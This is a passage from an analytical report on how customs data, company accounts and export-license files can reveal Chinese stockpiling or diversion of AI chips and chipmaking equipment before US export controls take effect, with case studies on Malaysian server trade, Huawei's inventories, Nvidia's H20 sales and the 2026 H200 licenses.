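Running the same calculation for earlier years and for similar goods that no control covers provides a baseline. If Malaysian and Chinese figures for printer trade always differ by 30 percent, a 30 percent difference for servers is weak evidence of anything unusual.

### Servers from Malaysia to China

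In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI published the best-known use of this method on AI hardware, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, a gap of $3.2 billion.

Transport costs explain very little of the gap. Allowing a generous 5 percent for freight and insurance lowers the Chinese figure to about $3.6 billion and the gap to $3.0 billion. Shipping would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers to close the gap. Timing doesn't explain it either. A whole month of trade falling outside the two-year period on one side only would account for roughly $160 million.

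Transit through Hong Kong or Singapore is a stronger explanation because it could account for the entire gap. An analyst can test it by checking whether Malaysia recorded unusually large server exports to those two places. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for export control purposes, so if the servers contained restricted chips and went through Hong Kong, transit would explain the gap without making the shipments lawful.

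Malaysia has its own server factories, and some of the $3.8 billion may be ordinary servers made there. Tables based on country of origin should not count a Taiwanese rack like Gigabyte's as an import from Malaysia, unless the importer gave the wrong country or a Malaysian company had changed the product enough to make it Malaysian. Part of the gap may therefore have nothing to do with AI chips, and some smuggled racks may be missing from it.

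Diversion remains a plausible explanation because it would produce this pattern of large recorded imports and small recorded exports. A Malaysian trader sending restricted chips to China has good reason to hide the destination, and since 2025 has needed a Malaysian permit for American AI chips. A Chinese importer has less reason to hide the purchase, since selling chips that the United States controls is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). However, Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips, so some Chinese importers may have disguised theirs too, in which case the gap would understate the diversion.

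Some of the imports could be lawful chips. Nvidia could legally sell the H20 in China until April 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that China had imported almost $18 billion worth by then. If some arrived in servers from Malaysia, they would raise China's import figure, but they would not easily explain the missing exports, since sellers of lawful goods had no need to hide their destination.

The $3.2 billion gap would cover about 11,000 servers at $280,000 each, or some 90,000 chips if each server held eight. That would be a sizable part of the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China by all routes through 2025, although newer chips count for more than one H100 each. This assumes the whole gap was spent on AI servers, which can't be confirmed from the customs codes.

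The figures are some evidence of large-scale diversion through Malaysia, but they do not identify any restricted chips. They also do not show whether shipments surged just before the H20 requirement of April 2025, because a two-year total is the same whether the servers arrived evenly or mostly in the weeks before it. An analyst needs the gap for each month to detect a surge.

### Chipmaking machines in 2023

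China's imports of chipmaking machines in 2023 are a clearer case of a rush, because the trade was mostly lawful and the importers had little reason to hide it. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July 2023. The Dutch government published its controls on 30 June and put them into force on 1 September. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. It said that it could still ship the affected models until the end of the year under existing licenses, so the effective deadline for those machines was 1 January 2024.

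Chinese customs figures rose around all of these dates:

| Period in 2023 | Imports | Value | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July | Chipmaking machines, all countries | Nearly $5 billion | Up about 70% |
| July to September | Chipmaking machines, all countries | About $8.7 billion | Up 93%; from the Netherlands, more than six times as much |
| October | 21 lithography machines from the Netherlands | About $670 million | |
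| November | 16 lithography machines from the Netherlands | About $760 million | About ten times as much |
| December | Lithography machines from the Netherlands | About $1.1 billion | About eleven times as much |

The Financial Times reported the summer figures in August 2023 and named the Netherlands and Japan as the main sources. Nikkei reported the third-quarter figures, and Bloomberg reported the December figures. Bloomberg also put China's imports of chipmaking machines for the whole year at almost $40 billion, up 14 percent, or about $3.3 billion a month. That is well above the monthly average for the summer, which was reported as exceptional, so the three news organizations probably counted different sets of customs codes. Combining their figures into one series would create a false jump.

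The rush was visible in monthly imports of a narrow product category from one country, but not in the yearly total, where a 14 percent rise looks like ordinary growth. The category could be tracked because China's eight-digit codes separate lithography machines from the rest of heading 8486. No comparable code separates AI servers from other servers.

The average price of a Dutch machine rose from about $32 million in October to $48 million in November. The Dutch controls covered ASML's more advanced and expensive models, so a rush to get them would raise the average. But two months are too few to be sure, because a handful of expensive machines can shift the average.

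The jump also had causes unrelated to the deadline. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. China was also building many factories for older types of chips, and these factories mostly used machines that the controls didn't cover. Imports from the Netherlands stayed high for much of 2024, although a simple rush to beat the deadline should have been followed by a slump. The deadline probably explains much of the December peak, but a smaller part of the growth over the year.

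The country recorded as a machine's source can also differ from its maker's home country. Chinese customs data in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* show that direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by more than 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion. Imports from Singapore reached $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. American equipment makers have factories in both countries, and much of the supply had moved there, so the figure for direct imports alone overstates how much Chinese access to American machines fell.

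### Records of single shipments

Some countries release records of individual shipments, and commercial data vendors obtain others. Unlike monthly totals, these records can include the buyer's name and the chip model. Shipping records from the vendor ImportGenius, for example, show that an Indonesian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit.

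*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner, uses export records to identify six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. One route went through a Vietnamese company in July and October 2024. The American nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched more widely and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These were worth about $13.4 million, equal to 0.4 percent of the gap in the Malaysian server figures.

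Such searches find only shipments whose records name the chip, so their totals are minimums. They can still date a purchase precisely. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a Hong Kong company, identified in the C4ADS findings, that traded $8.7 million of chips on one day in March 2025, and suggests that it was preparing for the controls of April 2025. The timing is consistent with a rush, but one company's trade on one day could have other causes. Some records of valuable shipments lacked a weight or freight cost, or had suspiciously round values.

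### False labels and late figures

Malaysian customs has found falsely declared servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport at least twice in 2026. In June it seized 72 servers with AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit, that a trader had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October it intercepted another 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, labelled as electric components. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials suspect the same syndicate was behind both cases and three other attempts.

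If a trader declares a server as a computer part, its value appears under customs code 8473.30 instead of 8471.50. A comparison of servers alone then shows a gap, but a comparison of computers, parts and chips combined does not, so analysts should run both. Neither comparison helps if the trader also understates the value, or if the goods pass through an airport free zone that the trade statistics leave out.

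Publication delays make customs data less useful while a control window is still open. On 4 December 2026, about two weeks after the remote-access rule took effect, the latest figures available for Taiwan, Malaysia and China were, by the usual schedules, those for October. They could show a rush after the August leak, but not what happened in the final weeks. Goods shipped under the savings clause could arrive until 19 December, and China's detailed figures for that month normally appear in late January.

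The November figures will be hard to interpret even when they are complete. The Rakyat Post reports that Nvidia told manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the rule took effect. Suppose suppliers that normally ship $10 million of servers a day to one of these countries shipped $15 million a day for the first 18 days of November and then stopped. The month's total would be $270 million, 10 percent below the usual $300 million, even though daily shipments had risen 50 percent before the pause.

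Monthly figures also move for reasons unrelated to policy. In a Federal Reserve (2026) series, world imports of AI-related goods fell 17 percent between January and February 2022, months before the first American controls on AI chips. February is a short month, and many Asian factories close for the Lunar New Year. Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years avoids some false alarms.

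Customs data can at best show where the hardware went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. These shares are based on the location of the chips, so a server in Malaysia counts as Malaysian whether a local bank uses it or a Chinese developer rents it over the internet. The import declaration is the same in both cases.

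## What company accounts show

Company accounts show each company's purchases separately, while a customs total combines those of every company that uses the same route. A listed chipmaker or cloud company publishes what it sold, bought and still holds, usually every quarter, and auditors check the figures once a year. However, accounts give amounts of money rather than numbers of chips, and they appear weeks or months after the transactions.

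### One order in two sets of books

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 1,000 chips in January at $12,000 each. It pays 20 percent in advance, receives the chips in March and switches them on in August. Signing the order does not change either company's balance sheet. When the buyer pays the deposit, the seller records $2.4 million as a contract liability, which is money received for goods it still owes, and the buyer records the same sum as a prepayment. In March the seller books $12 million of revenue and the buyer adds $12 million of equipment. Until August the buyer should list that equipment on a separate line for assets not yet in service, often called construction in progress.

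Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it has to commit months ahead to buying chips and memory from its suppliers. It discloses the total of these purchase commitments in the notes to its accounts, and the total can rise before any of the extra chips are made.

| Line in the accounts | What a rush does to it | Other reasons for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's purchase commitments | Rise as it reserves factory capacity | A new product |
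| Seller's customer prepayments | Rise if buyers pay to secure delivery | Stricter payment terms |
| Seller's inventory | Rises before shipment, then falls | Weak sales |
| Seller's revenue by region | Rises on delivery | Ordinary growth, new billing addresses |
| Seller's write-downs | Rise if the control strands its goods | Outdated products |
| Buyer's prepayments | Rise before delivery | Larger projects |
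| Buyer's inventory | Rises if it builds chips into goods for sale | Unsold products |
| Buyer's capital spending | Rises if it uses the chips itself | New data centers |
| Buyer's equipment not yet in service | Rises if the chips sit idle | Construction delays |

Where a stockpile appears in a company's accounts depends on its business. Huawei builds chips into phones, servers and network equipment, so its unused chips count as inventory. A cloud company such as Alibaba runs chips in its own data centers and would normally record them as equipment, so an analyst who checked only its inventory would probably miss a stockpile.

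### Huawei's inventory before and after its blacklisting

The usual measure of a manufacturer's stock is days of inventory:

days of inventory = inventory at year-end ÷ cost of sales for the year × 360

The result is roughly how long the company could keep selling at that year's pace without buying or making anything more. The formula uses cost of sales instead of revenue because companies generally value inventory at cost.

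BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019 and added more of its affiliates on 19 August. Suppliers then needed a license to send Huawei anything covered by US export rules. Huawei has no listed shares, but it publishes yearly accounts. The figures below, in billions of yuan, come from its *2019 Annual Report* and *Annual Report 2020*.

| Year | Inventory at year-end | Cost of sales | Days of inventory |
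|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 94.5 | 443.0 | 77 |
| 2019 | 165.4 | 536.1 | 111 |
| 2020 | 167.7 | 564.2 | 107 |

The 2020 inventory figure includes some contract costs, which made up about 1 percent of the same total a year earlier.

Huawei was also growing in 2019, and its cost of sales rose 21 percent. If its inventory had risen at the same rate, it would have ended the year at about 114 billion yuan. It was 51 billion yuan higher than that, or roughly $7 billion.

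Only part of the excess was stockpiled components. Raw materials, which should include unused chips, rose from 35.4 billion to 58.5 billion yuan, or from 29 to 39 days of sales. Finished goods nearly doubled, to 52.2 billion yuan. Huawei notes that the listing affected sales of some of its products, so some of these goods may have been phones it could not sell.

Some analysts instead use the average of the opening and closing inventory, which gives only 87 days for 2019 because the 2018 figure was low. Both methods are legitimate, but comparing a result from one with a result from the other introduces a change that comes only from the formula.

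The yearly figures do not separate purchases made before 16 May 2019 from later ones. The 2018 baseline may already have been high, because the US government had cut off another Chinese telecom company, ZTE, for about three months that year. Huawei could still buy many foreign-made chips after its listing, so some of the increase was probably preparation for stricter controls.

BIS imposed those controls in May 2020, when it extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs. Factories had 120 days to deliver chips already in production. Huawei's inventory may therefore have peaked in September and fallen by December, which would explain why the year-end figure hardly changed.

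Huawei's debts to its suppliers changed more than its inventory did. They rose 44 percent in 2019, while its advance payments to suppliers stayed at about 2.9 billion yuan, so Huawei seems to have bought the extra stock on credit rather than with deposits. In 2020 the debts fell 45 percent. Either a sharp drop in purchases late in the year or faster payment of bills would have this effect.

Some of the purchases lost their value. In 2019 Huawei wrote down 3.8 billion yuan of inventory, up from 5 million in 2018, mainly because the listing had left it with materials it might not be able to use. By the end of 2020 it had set aside 15.4 billion yuan for expected losses on supply contracts it could not cancel, up from 4.5 billion. A large stockpile of one component is worth little if export controls block another component needed for the same product.

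Total inventory can also hide a large stock of one component. Cha's *Event on the 31st* reports that in March 2021 Huawei's rotating chairman, Ken Hu, said the company had stockpiled enough chips for two years, although its total inventory covered only 107 days of sales. Both figures can be correct, because if certain chips accounted for 10 percent of Huawei's costs, a two-year supply of them would add only 72 days to the total.

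### The H20 orders of early 2025

On 2 April 2025, a week before the US government notified Nvidia of the H20 license requirement, The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s since January. Its sources were two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. Later that month, Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reported that the three companies had asked for about a million H20s, ideally by the end of May. One of its sources valued these orders at over $12 billion and said chips worth several billion had arrived.

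These reports don't necessarily conflict, because The Information's total may include other buyers and less urgent orders. Both are also consistent with a price of about $12,000 a chip, since IFP converted the $16 billion into about 1.3 million chips.

Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter from 27 January to 27 April, all before the requirement took effect. According to the transcript of the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the company could not ship another $2.5 billion. Converge Digest's *Nvidia data center revenue surges to $39.1B despite China export hit* reports that Nvidia expected to lose a further $8 billion of revenue in the next quarter.

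| Measure | Value | Chips at $12,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, January to March (The Information) | At least $16 billion | About 1.3 million |
| Rush orders from three companies (Nikkei Asia) | Over $12 billion | About 1 million |
| H20 sales, 27 January to 9 April (Nvidia) | $4.6 billion | About 380,000 |
| H20 sales blocked in the same quarter (Nvidia) | $2.5 billion | About 210,000 |
| Expected loss in the next quarter (Nvidia) | $8 billion | About 670,000 |

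The three Nvidia figures add up to $15.1 billion, close to the value of the orders The Information reported. This supports the report, but the match may be partly coincidence. Nvidia could have filled some of the January orders before its quarter began, and its forecast for the next quarter may have included orders it expected but had not yet received.

Press summaries sometimes report orders as deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* reports that Chinese companies spent over $16 billion on H20s, more than three times Nvidia's H20 sales for the quarter. TechNode reported that the three companies had "secured" a million chips, but added that full delivery was uncertain. Nikkei Asia had reported that the companies asked for a million and received fewer.

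### What the write-down measures

On 15 April Nvidia forecast a charge of up to $5.5 billion, and in May it booked $4.5 billion. A company takes such a charge, which reduces its profit, when it no longer expects to recover the cost of its goods. Nvidia's charge covered H20s and parts it held and supplies it had promised to buy. Nvidia linked these to orders received before 9 April.

The $4.5 billion charge is based on what the goods cost Nvidia, so it doesn't measure lost sales. If making an H20 cost half its selling price, the goods would have sold for $9 billion. At Nvidia's average margin for the quarter, which Converge Digest gives as 71.3 percent without the charge, they would have sold for almost $16 billion. The true figure depends on the H20's margin and on how much of the cost Nvidia could recover by reusing materials.

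The charge is good evidence that Nvidia had prepared for large deliveries. Reported orders can include some that buyers later cancel, but a company has little reason to spend billions on goods for a single market unless it expects to sell them. The charge doesn't measure idle stock in China, since the goods it covers never reached Chinese buyers.

### How large the rush was

Nvidia's quarterly filings also break down its revenue by region. Its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, barely moved during the H20 rush:

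| Quarter ended | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2024 | $2.5 billion | 10% |
| 28 July 2024 | $3.7 billion | 12% |
| 27 October 2024 | $5.4 billion | 15% |
| 26 January 2025 | $5.5 billion | 14% |
| 27 April 2025 | $5.5 billion | 13% |
| 27 July 2025 | $2.8 billion | 6% |

Revenue from China shows no peak in early 2025 because H20 sales stopped with more than two weeks of the quarter left. With the $2.5 billion in blocked sales included, it would have been $8.0 billion for the quarter, 45 percent more than in the quarter before.

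Daily sales show roughly how much the rush added. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the 72 days before the notice, or about $64 million a day. *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025) cites analysts' estimates that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion. That is $33 million a day over the full year, or $44 million a day if sales began in April. At those rates, Nvidia would have sold $2.4 billion to $3.1 billion of H20s in 72 days. The extra deliveries therefore came to $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion, or some 120,000 to 190,000 chips.

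This range depends heavily on the baseline. Chinese revenue rose during 2024, so the normal pace by January 2025 was probably higher than the 2024 average, which would make the rush smaller than estimated. But Nikkei Asia's sources said the companies began preparing in 2024 for a cut-off. If they were already stockpiling then, the baseline includes part of the rush and the estimate is too low. Either way, the extra deliveries were probably far smaller than the 1.3 million chips on order.

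### Stockpiling or demand for DeepSeek

Chinese companies also had an ordinary reason to buy H20 chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that was cheap to run and quickly became popular. Tencent began adding DeepSeek's models to its WeChat app in February. The H20 was well suited to running such models. Nolan cites a February Reuters report in which several sources attributed the surge in orders mainly to DeepSeek and not to fear of new controls.

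Nikkei Asia's sources gave more weight to the expected control. An executive at a Chinese technology company said every major competitor had stockpiled H20s: "it wasn't banned at the time, and given its strong performance, why not?" A supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba said its customers were calm after the cut-off because they had prepared for it. Nikkei interviewed these sources after the control was imposed, when it was easy to describe earlier purchases as foresight, whereas Reuters' sources spoke before anyone knew the date.

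The requested delivery date is stronger evidence of a rush than the size of the orders. Nikkei Asia describes a million chips as roughly a year's supply, and the companies wanted them within a few months. Even if DeepSeek had doubled the companies' needs, the chips would have lasted about six months. A company worried only about demand could have spread its deliveries over the year, although Nvidia's long queue was also a reason to order early.

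The accounts give little evidence of whether the delivered chips sat idle. Tom's Hardware mentions unused AI infrastructure in China, but also a warning from H3C, a large Chinese server maker, about possible shortages of Nvidia chips. Both could be true if the unused data centers were in the wrong places or had older hardware. A shortage at H3C would suggest customers were installing H20s quickly, in which case the rush increased China's working computing power more than its idle stock.

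### The orders overtaken in October 2023

The October 2023 rule put in doubt over $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024, about a third as much as the H20 orders reported in 2025. Nvidia was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early, so an unknown share may have reached China before the requirement took effect.

Nvidia's revenue from China rose from $1.6 billion in the quarter to April 2023 to $4.0 billion in the quarter to October. Revenue from the rest of the company grew just as fast during the AI boom, so China's share was about 22 percent in both quarters. The share's fall to 9 percent in the following quarter is clearer evidence of the control's effect than the earlier rise in revenue is of stockpiling.

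Nvidia took no charge in 2023 comparable to the one for the H20. A spokesperson told Lim that the controls would have no meaningful near-term impact and that the company was allocating its chips among many customers. Nvidia could replace much of the lost Chinese business because buyers elsewhere wanted the same kinds of chips, but it had designed the H20 specifically for China. The lack of a write-down in 2023 therefore doesn't rule out a rush by Chinese buyers.

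### Invoices, intermediaries and private buyers

Revenue by region can be misleading because Nvidia based its regional figures on the customer's billing address. In the year to January 2025, according to Nikkei Asia, Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but less than 2 percent by shipments. Nvidia's total revenue was $130.5 billion, so it billed more than $20 billion of goods to Singapore and shipped them elsewhere. This was more than its $17.1 billion in revenue from China.

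Many international companies have all their invoices sent to one office for convenience, so the gap is not evidence that the goods went to China. But it is large enough that a rush of Chinese purchases before export controls take effect could go unnoticed. If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys servers for a data center in Malaysia, Nvidia may record the revenue under Singapore, although a Chinese company will use the chips. Nikkei Asia reports that Chinese companies were exploring partnerships with telecom operators and purchases through overseas subsidiaries and affiliates.

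In its forecast for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center computing products in China. That assumption is weak evidence of how much computing power Chinese companies were buying or renting abroad.

Distributors and server makers can also hold stockpiles. Nvidia often sells chips to a server maker such as H3C, which builds them into machines for cloud companies. Nvidia can book its revenue when the server maker takes control of the chips, even if they then stay in the server maker's warehouse for four months. To find such a stockpile, an analyst needs the intermediary's inventory figures as well as the accounts of Nvidia and the final customer. Adding the server maker's sales to Nvidia's would count the same chips twice.

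Private companies disclose even less. Nikkei Asia's sources named ByteDance as one of the most aggressive buyers of H20s, but it is privately owned and does not publish full quarterly accounts. Alibaba and Tencent publish their capital spending, but their totals combine chips with buildings, power equipment and networks. Even a separate line for equipment not yet in service would not distinguish H20s from cooling systems.

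The buyer's government can also cause a fall in orders. Liu reported in *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns* that China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia's chips in 2025, shortly after the company reached an agreement with President Trump to resume sales. Attributing all of the later fall in Chinese revenue to American controls would overstate their effect.

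### Accounts arrive after the window

Nvidia published its H20 sales on 28 May 2025, seven weeks after the license requirement took effect. Its 15 April filing came sooner because companies can announce a large loss before their quarterly results, but that was also after the requirement took effect. Huawei published its 2019 accounts ten months after the United States added it to the Entity List. None of these figures could have helped officials decide whether to shorten the period before a control took effect.

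The same delay applies to the remote-access rule of November 2026. Nvidia's quarter that ended on 25 October includes about two months of sales after the August leak, but none from the final weeks before the rule. Sales from those final weeks fall in the quarter that ends on 31 January 2027. If Nvidia keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish those results in late February, after the relief for goods en route and for data centers has ended.

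## What license files and export declarations show

A seller that needs an export license must describe the sale to the government beforehand, usually with the buyer's name and the number of chips. License files can therefore contain the earliest official record of a planned purchase, while a company's accounts record the sale only after it happens. Sales that need no license don't appear in these files, so the files contain the least information before a product's first control and are most useful when a government tightens an existing control.

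Nvidia's H20 needed no license for China until 9 April 2025, so there are no license applications for the $4.6 billion of H20s that the company sold that quarter. License files omit Huawei's purchases before it joined the Entity List in May 2019 for the same reason. *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), counts 5 license applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List in 2018 and 1,751 in 2021. Most of that increase came from wider license requirements rather than more trade. In 2020, for example, BIS added SMIC, China's top chipmaker, to the list and extended the Huawei requirement to many more foreign-made goods.

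### From application to inspection

Suppose an American distributor wants to send 2,000 controlled chips from California to a cloud company in Shenzhen. It files an application through SNAP-R, BIS's online system, giving the ECCN, quantity and value. It also names the ultimate consignee, which receives the goods, and the end user, which may be a different company. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the application. BIS then approves it, denies it, or returns it without action if the application has serious gaps that BIS can't fix.

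Some license exceptions require exporters to notify BIS instead of applying for a license. To use the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which covers certain less powerful AI chips, an exporter to China must first send BIS the details of the sale and wait up to 25 days for an answer.

When the chips leave, the distributor or its agent files an electronic export declaration with US customs. It lists the date, port, product code, quantity, value and consignee, along with the license number or the code for a license exception. The Census Bureau compiles its public trade statistics from these declarations but leaves out the names. BIS can add up the shipments declared under one license and compare the total with the licensed amount. A license usually lasts four years, so if the distributor shipped 1,900 of its 2,000 licensed chips in the first two months, the buyer probably wanted them quickly.

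Officials can visit the consignee after shipment to see whether the chips are there and being used as stated. Unlike license files and export declarations, these checks could directly reveal idle stock, such as servers still in their crates. But officials can visit only a small share of consignees, and in China they need the government's cooperation.

| Record | Who normally sees it | What it misses |
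|---|---|---|
| License application | Applicant, BIS and the other reviewing departments | Goods that need no license; sales that a seller expects BIS to refuse |
| Exception notification | Exporter and the reviewing departments | Exceptions that require no notice |
| Export declaration | Exporter, its agent, customs, the Census Bureau and BIS | Goods that never enter the United States |
| Shipments counted against a license | Exporter and BIS | What happens after delivery |
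| Post-shipment check | BIS, embassy staff and the consignee | Sites that officials don't visit |

Export declarations, like American customs statistics, do not cover a server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia, even if American rules require a license for it. BIS then has to rely on the seller's records or on reports it required as a condition of the license.

### Who may publish the files

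Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act keeps license information confidential unless its release is in the national interest. A separate law protects individual export declarations. BIS says in its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that it shares license data with Congress when the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction requests it. The public has seen detailed figures mainly when the House Foreign Affairs Committee decided to release them.

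The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) also requires BIS to send Congress an annual report on license applications. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the report lists the applicant, recipient, item, value and decision, but only when the recipient is in an arms-embargoed country and on either the Entity List or a list of military end users. The first report was due in August 2026. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* that Congress could already request all of this information. The report will probably omit most applications for Nvidia's H200, because the terms for selling the chip to China exclude companies on the Entity List.

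Even the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may struggle to notice a rush before controls take effect while it is happening. In 2024, BIS said that extracting license data was a heavily manual process that used a system designed mainly in 2006 and required staff to check the results by hand.

### Signs of a rush, and the Huawei and SMIC totals

An official with access to the files would look first for a jump in applications after a leak, then for quantities far above what a buyer has used before. Requests to ship early and licenses used up within weeks are stronger evidence, because they concern timing. New companies among the consignees may be genuine new businesses, but they can also mean that buyers are spreading their orders or hiding them. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a New York Times investigation of one such buyer,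 New Matrix, which received approval for H200s although reporters found no apparent activity at its listed address. Two analysts told the newspaper that the company might be a front for other firms.

Published license totals are rarely detailed enough for these tests. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on Huawei and SMIC for 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. Freifeld and Alper report in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods* (2021) that BIS approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's.

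The Huawei total doesn't measure a stockpile, although it was more than seven times the value of all the raw materials Huawei held at the end of 2019. The licenses ran for about four years, so the total spread evenly comes to roughly $15 billion a year. The Commerce Department told Freifeld and Alper that companies use only around half of all licenses. Of the 113 Huawei licenses, 80 covered non-sensitive goods that needed permission only because of who was buying. BIS says its approvals for Huawei have included office furniture and exercise equipment. A listed company may also be only an intermediary that never uses the goods.

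The approval rate depends on which applications are counted. Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* gives figures for 169 Huawei applications, of which BIS approved 113, denied 2, returned 48 without action and had yet to decide 6. BIS therefore approved 69 percent of the applications it had finished processing, but 98 percent of those it either approved or denied. A rise in returned applications could lower the 69 percent figure without any change in how often BIS denies applications.

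Timing is the main obstacle to using these totals as evidence of a rush. SMIC joined the Entity List in December 2020, in the middle of the period, and its suppliers would have had to apply for licenses even without a rush. A total for the whole period also can't show whether applications came in a burst. *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023) gives the committee's figures for the first quarter of 2022, but these cover all Chinese companies on the list, so comparing them with the earlier totals would not reveal a trend.

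### The terms for selling H200s to China

The H200 rule of January 2026 requires much more information from applicants than an ordinary license application does. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X. If the applicant provides the required certifications, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the sale case by case instead of presuming denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this policy only to exports from the United States. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on its way to China, which should create an export declaration that a direct shipment would not.

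The best-known condition caps shipments to China and Macau at 50 percent of shipments to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s for US use, it may ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The rule's introduction counts units, while the binding text counts total TPP. The two measures give the same limit for identical chips, but they would differ if a seller counted versions of different speeds together. If the version sent to China and Macau had half the TPP of the US version, the cap would allow 1,000,000 chips measured by TPP and 500,000 measured by units.

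The cap counts American shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the application and doesn't limit the pace of exports, so a seller with licenses could use its whole allowance in the last month before a new control. Several applications can also each fit under the cap but together exceed it, so BIS has to keep a running total.

| Condition | What it could reveal about stockpiling | What it can't reveal |
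|---|---|---|
| 50 percent cap | How much of the seller's allowance remains, and how fast it is shrinking | Whether the buyer uses the chips |
| Proof of sufficient US supply | Whether Chinese orders are delaying American ones | Why Chinese buyers want the chips |
| Customer checks and site security | Whether the buyer has a real facility for the chips | How soon it will install them |
| List of remote users | Whether anyone is waiting to rent the computing power | How much each user will rent |
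| Test by an independent US laboratory | When shipments are about to leave, and whether they bunch before a deadline | An exact count, since a laboratory may test samples |

The remote-user list must include intended customers that are located in, or have a parent company headquartered in, China, Macau, Russia or five other countries. A cloud company that asks for 50,000 chips but names few customers may be stockpiling, or it may want to train its own models, which requires no outside customers.

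Applicants must also give each chip's peak power consumption. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 445,000 of them would need about 310 megawatts, not counting the rest of the server or the cooling. If the buyer's site had only 100 megawatts available, most of the chips would have to go unused or be sent elsewhere.

### The applications of 2025 and 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 and MI325X sales to China, according to JD Supra. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that applications then accumulated. They draw on records that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November 2026 in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), which has an automated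 byline, reports that across 21 applications up to 11 May, applicants requested 3,444,160 chips and received approval for 879,868.

The requests came to more than three times the roughly one million H20s that Nvidia sold in China in 2024, and each H200 is far more powerful. But this jump came after the US loosened a control. Sellers have little reason to apply for licenses when BIS presumes denial, so earlier files missed demand that appeared after the announcement. Some buyers may have wanted a reserve in case the US reversed its policy again, but the totals don't distinguish them from buyers who were short of chips.

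Applicants may also have asked for more than they expected to get. Alibaba requested about 950,000 chips and received approval for 75,000. The same demand can also appear more than once if several sellers apply to supply one buyer or a seller refiles an application. This may be why the figures for Tencent are hard to reconcile. Eastland and Ford report that BIS approved Tencent's full request of 150,000 chips, while J News Network describes a single Nvidia application of 19 December for 445,000.

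Officials can also change when licenses are approved. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia says the review and licensing process took more than half a year. A cluster of approvals in one month may therefore reflect how fast the agency worked rather than a rush by buyers.

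Far fewer chips shipped than BIS approved. The decision records mark the licenses as approved but not shipped, and in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. China also restricted deliveries through its own import licenses. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland.

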